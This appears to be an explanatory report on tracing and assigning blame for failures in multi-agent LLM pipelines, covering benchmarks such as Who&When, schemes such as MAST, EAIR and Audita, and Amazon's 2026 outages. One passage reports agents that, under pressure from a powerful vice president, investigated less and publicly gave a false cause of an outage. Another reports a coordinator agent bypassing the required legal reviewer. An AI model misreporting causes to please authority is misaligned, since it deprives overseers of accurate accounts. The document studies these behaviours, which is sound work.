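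Attribution becomes much simpler if the pipeline saves an answer that someone can check at every handoff. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested this on 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question with that proposal in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Each agent's answer was a single letter, so a program could compare all three with the correct one. If the final answer was wrong, it applied these rules:

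- If the executor had been right, the error began with the critic.
- If the planner had been right but the executor wrong, the error began with the executor.
- If both had been wrong, the error began with the planner.

The program also counted how often each agent corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong. These counts can show, for example, that a critic introduces more errors than it corrects.

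The rule for blaming the planner is questionable, because the executor might have got the question wrong even with a good plan. Barrak's rules identify the earliest mistake that nobody repaired, but they don't test whether correcting it would have changed the result. That would require rerunning the executor with a correct plan.

Barrak also compared simple pipelines with ones that used structured, recorded handoffs. The structured version was more accurate in 17 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 5. The largest gain was on programming questions, where the accuracy of a pipeline of three Claude Sonnet agents rose from 61% to 98%. Keeping records can't by itself improve an answer, so the gain probably came from giving the next agent clearer and more consistent information.

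Few real handoffs consist of a single letter. The same approach would work for the research agent's $71 million figure, but an investigator would still have to read the writing agent's input and judge whether the remark about supplier prices followed from it.

### When there is no clear answer

The experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about roughly a fifth of their own cases. When they voted on one another's uncertain cases, they initially disagreed on 9% to 50% of them, depending on who was judging whom. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured agreement between their labellers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The labellers settled their differences through discussion, but a benchmark score counts only the agreed label as correct, so a model is marked wrong even if it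 gives an answer that one of the experts first preferred.

Some disagreements come from unclear handoffs. Wang and colleagues describe a run that failed because the agents ignored a requirement, such as a place being within a five-minute walk. It is unclear whether the agent coordinating the work failed to pass on the requirement or the agent searching the web overlooked it.

Omissions are particularly hard to trace to a step because the log has no entry for an action that never happened. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines failed retail tasks in which agents had often left something undone. The labels usually marked the last step, where the agent gave up, as the decisive one. Always naming the last step was therefore right 96% of the time, far more often than any real method. When the researchers told an AI judge to treat giving up as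 the decisive step, it scored 85% on one set of tasks and 31% on another. They concluded that most of its errors came from using a different definition of the decisive step. A high score can therefore reflect only where the labels tend to be placed, rather than an ability to find the cause of a failure.

Replay has the advantage of not relying on anyone's opinion about which mistake was worst, but it is subject to chance. Language models can respond differently to the same prompt, so a rerun may succeed even if the correction made no difference. Suppose that agents who simply try again succeed 10% of the time, and that five harmless steps come before the decisive one. A method that tests each step once and stops at the first success will blame a harmless step with probability

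1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or 41%. AgenTracer's replay works in this way, so some of its training labels are probably wrong, although the number depends on how often its reruns succeeded by luck.

Repeating each test many times reduces this problem. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that has an agent redo a step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. If correcting the research agent's figure raised the share of good reports from 10% to 80%, luck would be an unlikely explanation. But repetition can use many tokens. FAMAS, which also relies on repeated runs, used about 430,000 per long log, nearly eight times as many as CHIEF. Some steps also can't be repeated exactly, such as reading a web page that has since changed.

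More than one step can be decisive even if the reruns are reliable. If correcting the analyst agent's step includes having it recheck the accounts, then correcting either that step or the research agent's would prevent the error in the cost report. Choosing the earliest step is a convention, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges. The convention gives researchers one answer to score, but the earliest step isn't necessarily the easiest to fix.

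Other failures have no decisive step, because no single correction would produce an acceptable report. Suppose the firm also rejects any report that contains an invented explanation. If the research agent correctly reports $63 million, the writing agent may still make up a reason for the fall in costs. If the writing agent stops making up reasons but the research agent's error remains, the report still contains the wrong costs.

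Zhang, Yin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by assuming in their definition that later agents act correctly after the change, which would make the research agent's step decisive. In a replay, the real agents continue with their usual weaknesses, so the two approaches can give different answers for the same run.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that meaningfully pushed a run towards failure, rather than a single step. It leaves out ordinary trial and error, such as a search that finds nothing. In the cost report, it would label both the research agent's wrong figure and the writing agent's invented explanation. The labels still depend on the labellers' judgement, and they don't show how much each step contributed.

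## Was it poor execution, a missing review or an absent policy?

After finding the step that went wrong, a firm still needs to know why nobody caught the error. If the research agent misread the company's accounts, was anyone supposed to check its figure, and did that person do so? The answer affects what the firm should fix, because a better model won't stop people from approving reports unread, and a new rule won't help much if people already ignore the old one.

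### Four questions to ask in order

An investigator can distinguish the three diagnoses by asking:

1. Did the agent that produced the output fall short, given its inputs and instructions?
2. Did a rule require somebody to check this output?
3. Did the check happen, and did the reviewer have the evidence it needed?
4. Would changing that one thing have prevented the failure?

The answer to the first question depends on what the agent had to work with. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and sort possible causes into three groups:

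- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a poor source.
- Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

If the research agent had a clear page and read the wrong line, it made a cognitive error. An illegible scan would be a contextual factor, and software that cut off part of the page would be a system factor. Only the cognitive error is plainly an execution failure. Ezell and colleagues point out that cognitive errors come last in the chain and arise from the other factors, so an investigator who looks only at the mistake will tend to blame the agent too often.

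The second question is which rules were in force before the failure. An instruction to "review reports carefully" hardly counts as one, because it does not specify who should compare which figures with what. Written rules are better evidence than people's memories, since a custom that some managers followed can look like a rule after a failure.

A signature is not enough to answer the third question. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence. But if the reviewer had the evidence, examined it and still passed the error, the failure was poor execution rather than a missing review.

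An investigator needs to know what the reviewer could have opened as well as what the reviewer did open. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for investigating failures in companies' multi-agent systems, gives an AI auditor every document available during a run, including those that no agent consulted. The auditor can then distinguish missing information from information that the agents ignored.

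The fourth question rules out faults that made no difference. If the manager also skipped a required spelling check, that was a missing review, but it had nothing to do with the wrong costs. The question applies the test for a decisive step to a check or a rule instead of an agent's action. It is harder to answer for a rule, which works only if people follow it. Suppose managers would obey a new rule 80% of the time, and those who obeyed would notice 75% of wrong figures. The rule would then catch

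0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

or 60% of them. Its absence would be a plausible cause of the failure, but far from a certain one.

### Four versions of the cost report

In each version below, the research agent performed poorly, because it had a clear copy of the accounts and still reported $71 million instead of $63 million. The versions differ only in what happened at the final review.

| Version | What happened | Diagnosis of the review |
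|---|---|---|
| No rule | The firm asked managers to read reports for clarity, and the manager did so. | Absent policy |
| Rule ignored | The firm required managers to compare figures with the accounts. The manager had the accounts but did not open them. | Missing review |
| No source | The same rule applied, but the approval screen showed only the report, and the manager could not open the accounts. | Missing review |
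| Error overlooked | The same rule applied. The manager opened the accounts, looked at the wrong line and approved the figure. | Execution failure by the manager |

The two missing reviews need different fixes, because a reminder doesn't help a manager who can't open the accounts. That manager may also have done poor work, if the firm had told managers to refuse approval in such cases. When a manager ignores a rule, the firm has to find out why, since the deadline may leave no time to follow it.

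Every version of the failure has at least two causes, the research agent's mistake and the weak review. A correct figure would have prevented the failure, and a proper comparison with the accounts probably would have too. An investigator who asked only whether the work was poorly executed would blame the research agent every time and never find out that the firm had no rule.

Sometimes one missing definition explains several apparent mistakes. Suppose the accounts contain two cost lines, $63 million and $71 million, and the firm never said which one its reports should use. The research agent picks the wrong line, and the manager, who opens the accounts, picks it too. Each looks careless alone, but because both made the same choice, the missing definition is probably the main problem.

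### Labels for failed checks

A widely used scheme, MAST, classifies failures in multi-agent systems by what went wrong in the log. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by having six experts study about 150 logs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The experts described the failures they saw until they stopped finding new kinds. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups. An AI model then applied these labels to 1,642 logs from seven systems.

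| Group | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
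| Task verification | 24% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), no or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The individual figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found, not of runs. They come from the latest version of the paper. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, still uses older figures of about 42%, 37% and 21% for the three groups.

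In MAST, "incorrect verification" resembles an execution failure by a reviewer, and "no or incomplete verification" resembles a missing review, but neither label records whether anyone had required the check. In one case, a simulated software company called ChatDev wrote a chess program that compiled but had bugs when it ran, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. MAST uses the same label whether the designers had told an agent to run that test (a missing review) or had never asked for it (an absent policy).

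Another paper's use of MAST has the same gap. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that gave a confident probability although the earlier agents had supplied no substantial evidence. The paper classes this as inadequate checking, since the later agents never examined what they received. That description is correct, but preventing a repeat also requires knowing whether those agents had instructions to check it.

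Labelling a failed run with a fault does not show that the fault caused the failure. Cemri and colleagues found no or incomplete verification in 10% of ChatDev's successful runs and 10% of its failed ones. In MetaGPT, another system, the fault was more common in successful runs (16.7%) than in failed ones (5.6%). These percentages are consistent with only about 30 runs per system, so the MetaGPT difference could easily be chance. But the successful runs with this fault show that an unchecked output doesn't always lead to failure.

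Incorrect verification is more strongly linked to failure in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found it in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash; the figures were 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this link may come from the definition, because an agent that checks its wrong answer and accepts it has verified incorrectly, whatever made the answer wrong.

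MAST also reflects the systems the experts studied, whose agents shared a process and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that work for different people and keep private records. Some of their failures, such as never discovering that another agent has the capability they need, have no equivalent in MAST.

### A required check that nobody owns

EAIR focuses more on an organisation's rules. Ma and colleagues start with a condition that a workflow must preserve, such as a limit on total compensation for one customer, and then ask whether an interaction between agents helped to violate it. For instance, five service agents might each make a payment within their own limit but together exceed the limit for the customer.

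One of the 13 risks they define is "responsibility diffusion / verification vacuum". It arises when a required check has no clear owner and each participant's records point to someone else. Nothing shows that anybody carried out the check, but the case is still signed off or circulates indefinitely. In their example, a difficult contract moves between the procurement, legal and finance departments, and the approvers sign it although no department has reviewed the exception it contains. The definition excludes checks that somebody completed but got wrong.

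Two of the three diagnoses apply to this risk. The organisation required a check that never happened, so the review was missing. It also had not said who should do the check, which is a gap in the policy. Recording only the missing review could lead the organisation to remind all three departments of the requirement, and each might still assume that another would meet it.

Ma and colleagues tested a related risk, that work goes to the wrong reviewer, but not this one. In their test, AI agents had 12 hours to review a software contract worth $180,000 a year. A coordinating agent chose one of three reviewers based on each reviewer's own description of its ability and speed. One clause let subcontractors handle data in any country, which broke company policy, but only the legal reviewer could open the policy. An approval agent then received a summary with no field for the reviewer's identity.

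In 149 of 240 runs (62%), the coordinator bypassed the legal reviewer. The table shows what happened to the problem with the clause across all 240.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The reviewer fully identified the problem | 75 |
| The reviewer did not, but the summary still warned of a risk | 126 |
| The summary contained no warning, but the contract stopped at approval | 33 |
| The summary contained no warning, and the contract passed approval | 6 |

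Only 6 runs therefore went all the way from a missed problem to an approved contract. Someone who investigated only those 6 would greatly underestimate how often the contract went to the wrong reviewer. But the 149 is a poor measure of harm, because later steps usually kept the contract from going through without a warning.

The legal reviewer scored 84.1% for detecting the problem. A general-purpose reviewer, which received most of the work that bypassed the legal reviewer, scored 35.4%. Ma and colleagues describe these figures as the share of reviews that caught the clause, but neither corresponds to a whole number of reviews, so they are probably average scores that include half credit for partial answers.

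All three diagnoses apply to some extent. The general-purpose reviewer lacked the policy, so the relevant check was missing even though a review took place. The coordinator chose badly, but its instructions stressed the deadline, and it had no verified record of what each reviewer could do. When the researchers relaxed the deadline, bypassing fell from 23 of 30 runs to 6 of 30. The workflow also had no rule reserving such contracts for the legal reviewer. The legal reviewer scored below 100%, so some missed problems were execution failures by a reviewer with the right evidence.

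EAIR largely leaves out mistakes by a single agent. If one agent invents a figure and the next repeats it faithfully, Ma and colleagues do not count this as an interaction failure. They would count it if a handoff made the problem worse, such as by marking the figure as verified, dropping its source or approving something based on it. By this standard, the wrong costs became an interaction failure no later than when the manager approved the report.

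The table compares how the three schemes handle each diagnosis.

| Scheme | Execution failure | Missing review | Absent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Several labels, including incorrect verification | No or incomplete verification | No separate label |
| Ezell and colleagues | Cognitive errors | No separate category | Partly covered, through unclear tasks and instructions |
| EAIR | Only if an interaction contributes | Covered, including required checks without an owner | Covers unclear ownership, but not a check that nobody required |

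Ezell and colleagues' framework has no obvious place for a manager who skipped a required comparison, because its three groups concentrate on the agent, its tools and its task. This gap is a little surprising, since the framework is partly modelled on a scheme for aviation accidents that has separate levels for poor supervision and for the wider organisation.

### Does a successful fix reveal the cause?

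A fix can work without removing the cause of a failure. Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of fix on ChatDev and on AG2, a toolkit they used to build a team of agents for maths problems. One rewrote the agents' instructions, and the other changed the team's structure so that work could end only when a designated agent accepted the results of the checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly.

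| System and test | Original | New instructions | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2, maths problems, GPT-4 | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2, maths problems, GPT-4o | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| ChatDev, 32 programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short coding exercises | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

The largest gain was 15.6 percentage points, with ChatDev producing 13 working programs out of 32 instead of 8. The other 19 still failed, and Cemri and colleagues do not consider the improvement substantial. With GPT-4, the new structure made no significant difference on the maths problems.

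These gains are hard to trace to one diagnosis because each fix changed more than one thing. ChatDev's new instructions prevented junior agents from ending discussions and also told reviewers to look for unusual cases. Its new structure required the agents to satisfy every review but also gave them more attempts at the program, which could have helped even if the original reviews had been adequate.

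Ma and colleagues repaired their contract workflow by blocking any signature without a substantive legal review of the current contract. In 20 new runs, the agents signed nothing and referred every contract to someone else. All 20 contracts were defective, so this was the right outcome, but the test does not show whether the repaired workflow would let a sound contract through.

The repair is also weak evidence of where the original fault lay. A check just before the signature would stop a bad contract whether the coordinator chose the wrong reviewer, the reviewer missed the clause or the summary left out the warning. A successful test shows that the check can prevent the failure, but not that the other faults were unimportant or that adding the check was the best repair.

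### The dispute over Amazon's outages

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The longest lasted about six hours, during which customers could not check out or see their account details or product prices.

The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing described a trend of incidents linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the briefing also cited new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", which amounts to a diagnosis of absent policy. Roytburg adds that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting on the incidents. The Financial Times had seen both versions.

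Amazon gave a different account. It said that the outages were unrelated, that none involved code written by AI, and that only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this a user error and said that its systems had allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have.

The two sides also disagree about what happened next. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both accounts could be partly right. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shop. A rule that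 covered all such changes, whether or not AI was involved, would add reviews without singling out engineers who use AI. This is a guess, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether Amazon added the reported reviews.

The four questions show how much is unknown, even about the one incident that Amazon describes:

- Did the AI tool fall short? It did if it could see that the wiki page was old or had access to a newer one. If the page looked current and was the only source, the tool may have interpreted it reasonably. The engineer may also have fallen short, depending on how easy it was to check the advice.
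- Did a rule require a check? The Decoder notes that Amazon already had ordinary code reviews. Such a rule might cover the engineer's change without covering the advice behind it.
- Did the check happen, with the right evidence? Neither Amazon's statement nor the news reports say whether anyone reviewed the change, or whether a reviewer could have seen that it relied on an old page.
- Would one change have prevented the outage? An up-to-date wiki probably would have. A senior engineer might have recognised the bad advice, or might have trusted the same page.

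Amazon's remark about the broader impact adds another possible cause, the lack of any limit on the damage from one engineer's mistake. A technical limit might have kept the outage small even if nobody noticed the error. This helps explain how Amazon could say that the cause was unrelated to AI while also saying that the engineer had followed an AI tool's advice. Amazon treated the missing limit as the cause and the advice as background. Someone else could reasonably call the advice the cause, because changing either might have prevented most of the harm.

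### Interests and easy repairs

A failure often has several true causes, and people's interests can affect which one they choose to name. Amazon sells AI coding tools and expected to spend $200 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, so it had reason to prefer an explanation that did not blame AI. Engineers and journalists had interests too. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports that several engineers linked their growing load of urgent incidents to job cuts, a link Amazon disputes. Journalists had a stronger story if AI was responsible. These interests don't show that any account is false, and Amazon knows far more about the incidents than its critics do. But they are a reason to ask for the underlying records, especially when an organisation is diagnosing its own failure.

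Ma and colleagues simulated a similar conflict with AI agents instead of people. An agent had to establish the official cause of an outage. The company's records showed that an internal change had caused it, but a colleague's report blamed an outside supplier. When the colleague was a vice president with power over the agent's staffing and evaluation, the agent publicly blamed the supplier in 20.0% of 120 runs. When the colleague was an intern, it did so in 1.7%.

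The agents facing the vice president also investigated less, opening none of the relevant records in 26 runs, compared with 3 for the intern. Across the whole experiment, every agent that opened no records reached the wrong conclusion, while those that opened at least one were wrong 18.5% of the time. The size of the effect depends on the experiment's design, in which opening a restricted record took time and, under the vice president, put the agent's career at risk. But the experiment shows how a false diagnosis can become official without anyone lying about the evidence.

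How easy a problem is to fix can also influence the diagnosis. A company needs at most a day to remind an engineer to be careful, and not much longer to announce a new approval rule. Updating thousands of wiki pages might take months, and most companies can't retrain the model they use. If investigators work backwards from what they can change, they will tend to find user errors and missing approvals.

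Researchers make similar choices. Ezell and colleagues advise placing an ambiguous factor in whichever category best helps to identify a repair. Cemri and colleagues accept that some failures come from the limits of the models, but concentrate on those that better system design could reduce. This makes their schemes more useful to developers, but it also makes MAST's 44% for system design weak evidence that design causes 44% of failures, because researchers who look for problems that designers can fix will find many of them.

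Reviews that a company adds after a failure are particularly easy to misread. *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, treats Amazon's reported senior reviews as fact, calls the response telling, and concludes that the outages came from relying on immature technology without proper safeguards. This could be true, but the reviews are poor evidence for it, even setting aside Amazon's denial. A company that doesn't know why its website keeps failing may add reviews as a precaution, or to reassure customers and staff.

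Fewer outages after the change would not prove much either. Suppose a website has one severe incident a week on average, and the incidents are independent. It will have four or more in about 2% of weeks, or roughly one week a year. The week after such a week will have one incident on average, whether or not the company adds a review. Companies usually change their rules after an especially bad period, so almost any new rule will seem to work.

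A company could test the diagnosis more directly by mixing the original change with sound ones and giving them to senior engineers who don't know its history. The engineers would see only what a normal review would show. If most of them stopped the bad change and let the sound ones through, the lack of a senior review would be a credible cause. If most approved the bad change, the company would do better to start with the wiki.

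## How is responsibility divided when several causes combine?

Suppose that the investment firm required its manager to compare the cost report with the accounts, and the manager did not. The research agent's misreading and the skipped comparison then both helped to cause the failure. Asking who is responsible can mean three things:

- Causal contribution: would the failure still have happened if this party had acted differently?
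- Blame: did this party fall short of a duty that it could have met?
- Legal liability: who has to pay compensation or face a penalty under the relevant laws and contracts?

The questions of who contributed to a failure, who is to blame for it and who owes compensation can have different answers. An analyst agent that correctly divides a wrong figure contributes to a wrong report without deserving blame. A firm might have to compensate a client for the report even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

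### Failures without a single culprit

Attribution benchmarks such as Who&When usually expect one agent and one step as the answer, which doesn't suit every failure.

Suppose the firm rejects any report that contains a wrong figure. The research agent gets the costs wrong and another agent gets the revenue wrong. Either error is enough to cause the failure, which is called overdetermination. Correcting only one error would still leave a wrong figure in the report, so the failure has no decisive step, and changing one step at a time would suggest that neither agent made a difference.

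A faulty step may also have no effect on the result. Suppose a second research agent misreads the costs as $75 million, but the analyst agent uses the $71 million figure instead. Someone reading the log might blame the second agent, although its mistake changed nothing. This is preemption, because another cause brought about the failure first.

The cause can also be an omission, like the manager's skipped comparison, which leaves no step in the log to blame.

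### How Audita grades causes

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose an auditing system that handles all three situations. They designed it mainly for factories where AI models direct robots, but it also works on pipelines that produce text. Agents sign their messages and list the earlier messages they acted on, so an investigator can check who wrote what and whether anything is missing.

For each party, Audita answers four questions taken from the law of negligence:

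- Duty: what did the rules oblige the party to do?
- Breach: did the party fail to do it?
- Causation: did the party's conduct contribute to the outcome?
- Harm: how bad was the outcome?

Audita finds a party culpable only if it breached a duty and also contributed to the outcome.

To measure causation, Audita first discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome, which deals with preemption. It then looks for a set of causes, X, that would have prevented the failure if they had all been different. The set can't contain any unnecessary members. Sometimes the test works only if certain other conditions, W, stay as they were in the actual run. Each cause in X receives the grade

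1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| and |W| are the numbers of items in the two sets. If a party's actions appear in several such sets, its highest grade counts. Audita then reruns the workflow with the causes changed, to confirm that they mattered.

If the research agent had read the accounts correctly, the report would have been right. The set X therefore contains only the wrong figure, W is empty, and the wrong figure has a grade of 1 / (1 + 0) = 1. The manager could also have prevented the failure by making the comparison and noticing the error, so the skipped comparison has a grade of 1 too.

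When the costs and the revenue are both wrong, the firm would have had to correct both to save the report. X contains both errors and W is again empty, so each agent scores 1 / (2 + 0) = 1/2.

W matters in more complicated cases, such as when a backup agent would have supplied the same wrong figure if the research agent had reported nothing. Removing the research agent's figure alone would not have prevented that failure. But the backup was idle in the actual run, and if the investigator keeps it idle, removing the figure does prevent the failure. X and W then have one member each, and the research agent's grade is 1/2. In all of Du and Chen's simulated accidents, W is empty, so the grade is 1 divided by the number of causes that would have had to change together.

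The table adds two cases where someone broke a rule without affecting the outcome. It assumes the agents had a duty to report figures that matched the accounts.

| What happened | Causal grade | Breach of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong costs, and the manager skipped a required comparison | 1 for the agent, 1 for the manager | Both |
| Wrong costs and wrong revenue, each enough to spoil the report | 1/2 for each agent | Both |
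| Wrong figure that no later agent used | 0 | The agent |
| Required check skipped, but the output was correct | 0 | The reviewer |

It is unclear how often a failure is overdetermined, meaning that two errors were each enough to cause it. Du and Chen found no such case in 42 public records of robot accidents, where harm always required several failures together. Overdetermination is probably more common in long reports, because many of the figures could be wrong and a single wrong one may be enough to make the report unacceptable.

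### Why the grades need not sum to one

The grades add up to 2 in the first row of the table and to 1 in the second. The totals can differ because each grade measures how close a party's conduct came to deciding the outcome alone, not the party's share of a fixed total. Sometimes either of two parties could have prevented the failure.

Converting the grades into shares would give strange results. The analyst agent and the writing agent also score 1 in the first case because the error passed through their work, although Audita marks agents that only passed an error on. With four parties at 1, the manager's share would be a quarter. If the firm had added an agent to format the report, the manager's share would fall to a fifth, even though the manager had acted no differently.

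Shapley values, which come from game theory, give each party a share of responsibility. That share is the average difference the party makes when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parties one at a time. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, base a theory of responsibility on these values, partly because a party's share never falls when its influence grows.

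But Shapley values can't distinguish the two worked cases if only the two parties at fault are counted. The second fault makes the difference when the failure needs both, and the first does when either is enough, so each party makes the difference in half of the orders and the split is 1/2 and 1/2 in both cases. Audita's grades show that fixing one fault would have been enough when the failure needed both, but not when either could cause it. This helps a firm decide what to repair, but Audita does not supply the shares a firm needs to divide a bill.

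### Testing Audita on maths problems

Du and Chen tested Audita on a pipeline that solves maths word problems. A planner prepares the work, three solvers answer in parallel, an aggregator combines their answers by a fixed rule, and a verifier checks the result. The main tests used Qwen2.5-72B, an old open-weight model. The researchers generated three sets of 480 cases and planted faults in some of them, which produced 145 failures to explain.

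The table shows how far each method's grades were from the true ones, with 0 as a perfect score.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| AI judge that names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, with the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

The judge did badly because more than one agent was at fault in most failures. In 138 of the 145, a solver made an error and the aggregator also did not carry out a duty that would have prevented the failure.

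However, this comparison favours Audita by design. Du and Chen give a true grade of 0 to any party that caused a failure without breaching a duty, and Audita applies the same principle. A method that ignores duties will assign such parties some of the responsibility and lose points for it. The rise from 0.170 to 0.408 when Du and Chen removed duties from Audita therefore mostly reflects how they defined the right answer, and is not independent evidence that verdicts based on duties are fairer or more accurate.

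Findings of culpability depend heavily on this definition. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the findings reversed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that every verdict should include the standard used to reach it, which seems right. A more independent test would be to ask experienced investigators to judge the same failures without seeing Audita's rules.

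Audita's advantage over Shapley values is also fairly small. The gap between the two methods' errors is 0.053, and each method's error varied by about 0.04 between the three sets. With the weakest model, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita, 0.041 compared with 0.111.

A test on 300 simulated accidents caused by outside events is more persuasive. Audita never named a culprit, but the AI judges named one every time, even though they were told they could answer "none". Newer models may blame someone less often, but a firm that asks a model who caused a failure should first test whether it answers "nobody" when that is correct.

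Audita also depends on rerunning the workflow. With only old logs from Who&When to work from, a reduced version found the right agent in 40.8% of cases. Plain judges using the same model found it in 41.3% to 51.1%.

### Checks that nobody required

Audita counts an omission only if a registered duty required the missing action. If the firm had never asked anyone to compare the report with the accounts, the missing comparison would not appear in the analysis. The manager's approval might still receive a causal grade, but it would not count as a breach, and the research agent could be the only culpable party.

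Perhaps nobody would be culpable at all. In the maths pipeline, a solver's duty was to give the answer its working led to, so an honest mistake in that working was not a breach. If the research agent had a similar duty, a consistent misreading of the accounts would not be a breach either. A firm could therefore get fewer findings of fault by writing fewer rules, whereas an audit should encourage the opposite.

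Audita does need some limit on which omissions count. Nobody else at the firm compared the report with the accounts either, and without a limit the analysis would have to include even employees whose jobs had nothing to do with the report. Counting only failures to perform registered duties sets a clear limit, but it leaves out the absence of a policy.

One possible solution is to make the rule-maker a party with a duty. Du and Chen's definitions seem to allow this, because parties can be human supervisors as well as agents, and a duty can require someone to issue a message. The firm could register a duty for its head of research to issue a checking rule before anyone used the pipeline. If the head of research didn't issue one, that would count as an omission, and would score 1 if the rule would have prevented the failure.

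None of the paper's scenarios includes a rule-maker, though, and the idea has practical problems. Somebody has to register the duty before the failure, and a firm that never thought about checking is unlikely to have done so. When a supervisor fails to stop a robot, Audita can use the supervisor's written duties to calculate when the robot should have stopped. The rerun is harder for a rule that nobody wrote, because an investigator would have to guess its content and whether managers would have followed it. A rule-maker could also satisfy a simple duty to issue a rule by giving managers a vague one, such as "review reports carefully".

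Audita can therefore cover missing rules only if the firm has already decided who must write them. Otherwise, an investigator has to look for them separately.

### Responsibility gaps and many hands

When a harmful outcome can't be attributed to anyone, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises the four kinds that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished. In a culpability gap, nobody can be blamed. In the moral and public accountability gaps, nobody can explain why the outcome happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody was in a position to prevent it. These gaps can occur separately. With good logs, the investment firm might be able to explain how the $71 million reached the report and still find nobody to blame.

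Gaps in responsibility can arise when too many people contribute to a failure. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes this "many hands" problem in companies, where a bad outcome may not be clearly attributable to any one person, and argues that multi-agent systems create it too. Some of the contributors may be other companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act assigns obligations by role, and that companies supplying the tools agents use often have none of the roles it covers. If such a company's document reader garbled the accounts, the company would have contributed to the failure without breaching the Act, although a contract or another law might still make it liable.

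Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study when a process leaves gaps in responsibility. They assume that each party acts once, in a fixed order, as in a simple pipeline, and knows all earlier choices. A party is responsible for a bad outcome if it could have guaranteed a good one, whatever later parties did. There is a gap if nobody meets this condition, and responsibility is diffuse if more than one party does.

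Their example of a gap is clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, a board and then the governor must support it. If the board refuses and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, the governor is not responsible, because the governor could not overrule the board. But the board is not responsible either, since the governor might have refused anyway.

Changing the order in which agents act sometimes makes responsibility easier to assign. In another example, a woman and a man from a team of three dancers must wear the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles choose different colours without consulting one another, and none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If Ann chooses last, only she is responsible, because she can match either of the men after they have chosen.

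The main result concerns how hard it is to check a process for these problems:

- Deciding whether a process never has diffuse responsibility is Π₂-complete.
- Deciding whether it never has a gap is Π₃-complete.
- Deciding whether it has neither problem is Π₂-complete.

These are classes of difficult problems. Solving a Π₂ problem means deciding whether, for every choice of one set of values, some choice of another set meets a given condition. A Π₃ problem adds a further "for every", which is generally thought to make it harder. "Complete" means a problem is as hard as any in its class. Surprisingly, checking for both faults together is easier than checking for gaps alone.

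No method can check every large process efficiently, unless some widely held assumptions in computer science are wrong. A program can check a pipeline with four agents and a few choices each by trying every combination, but a firm with a large network of agents shouldn't expect a quick general test to find every gap.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), by the same researchers, examines who is responsible for the gap itself. Suppose nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned nobody, there is a gap, and the chair has "second-order" responsibility because assigning a reviewer would have prevented it. The chair's position closely resembles that of the firm's rule-maker when there is no policy.

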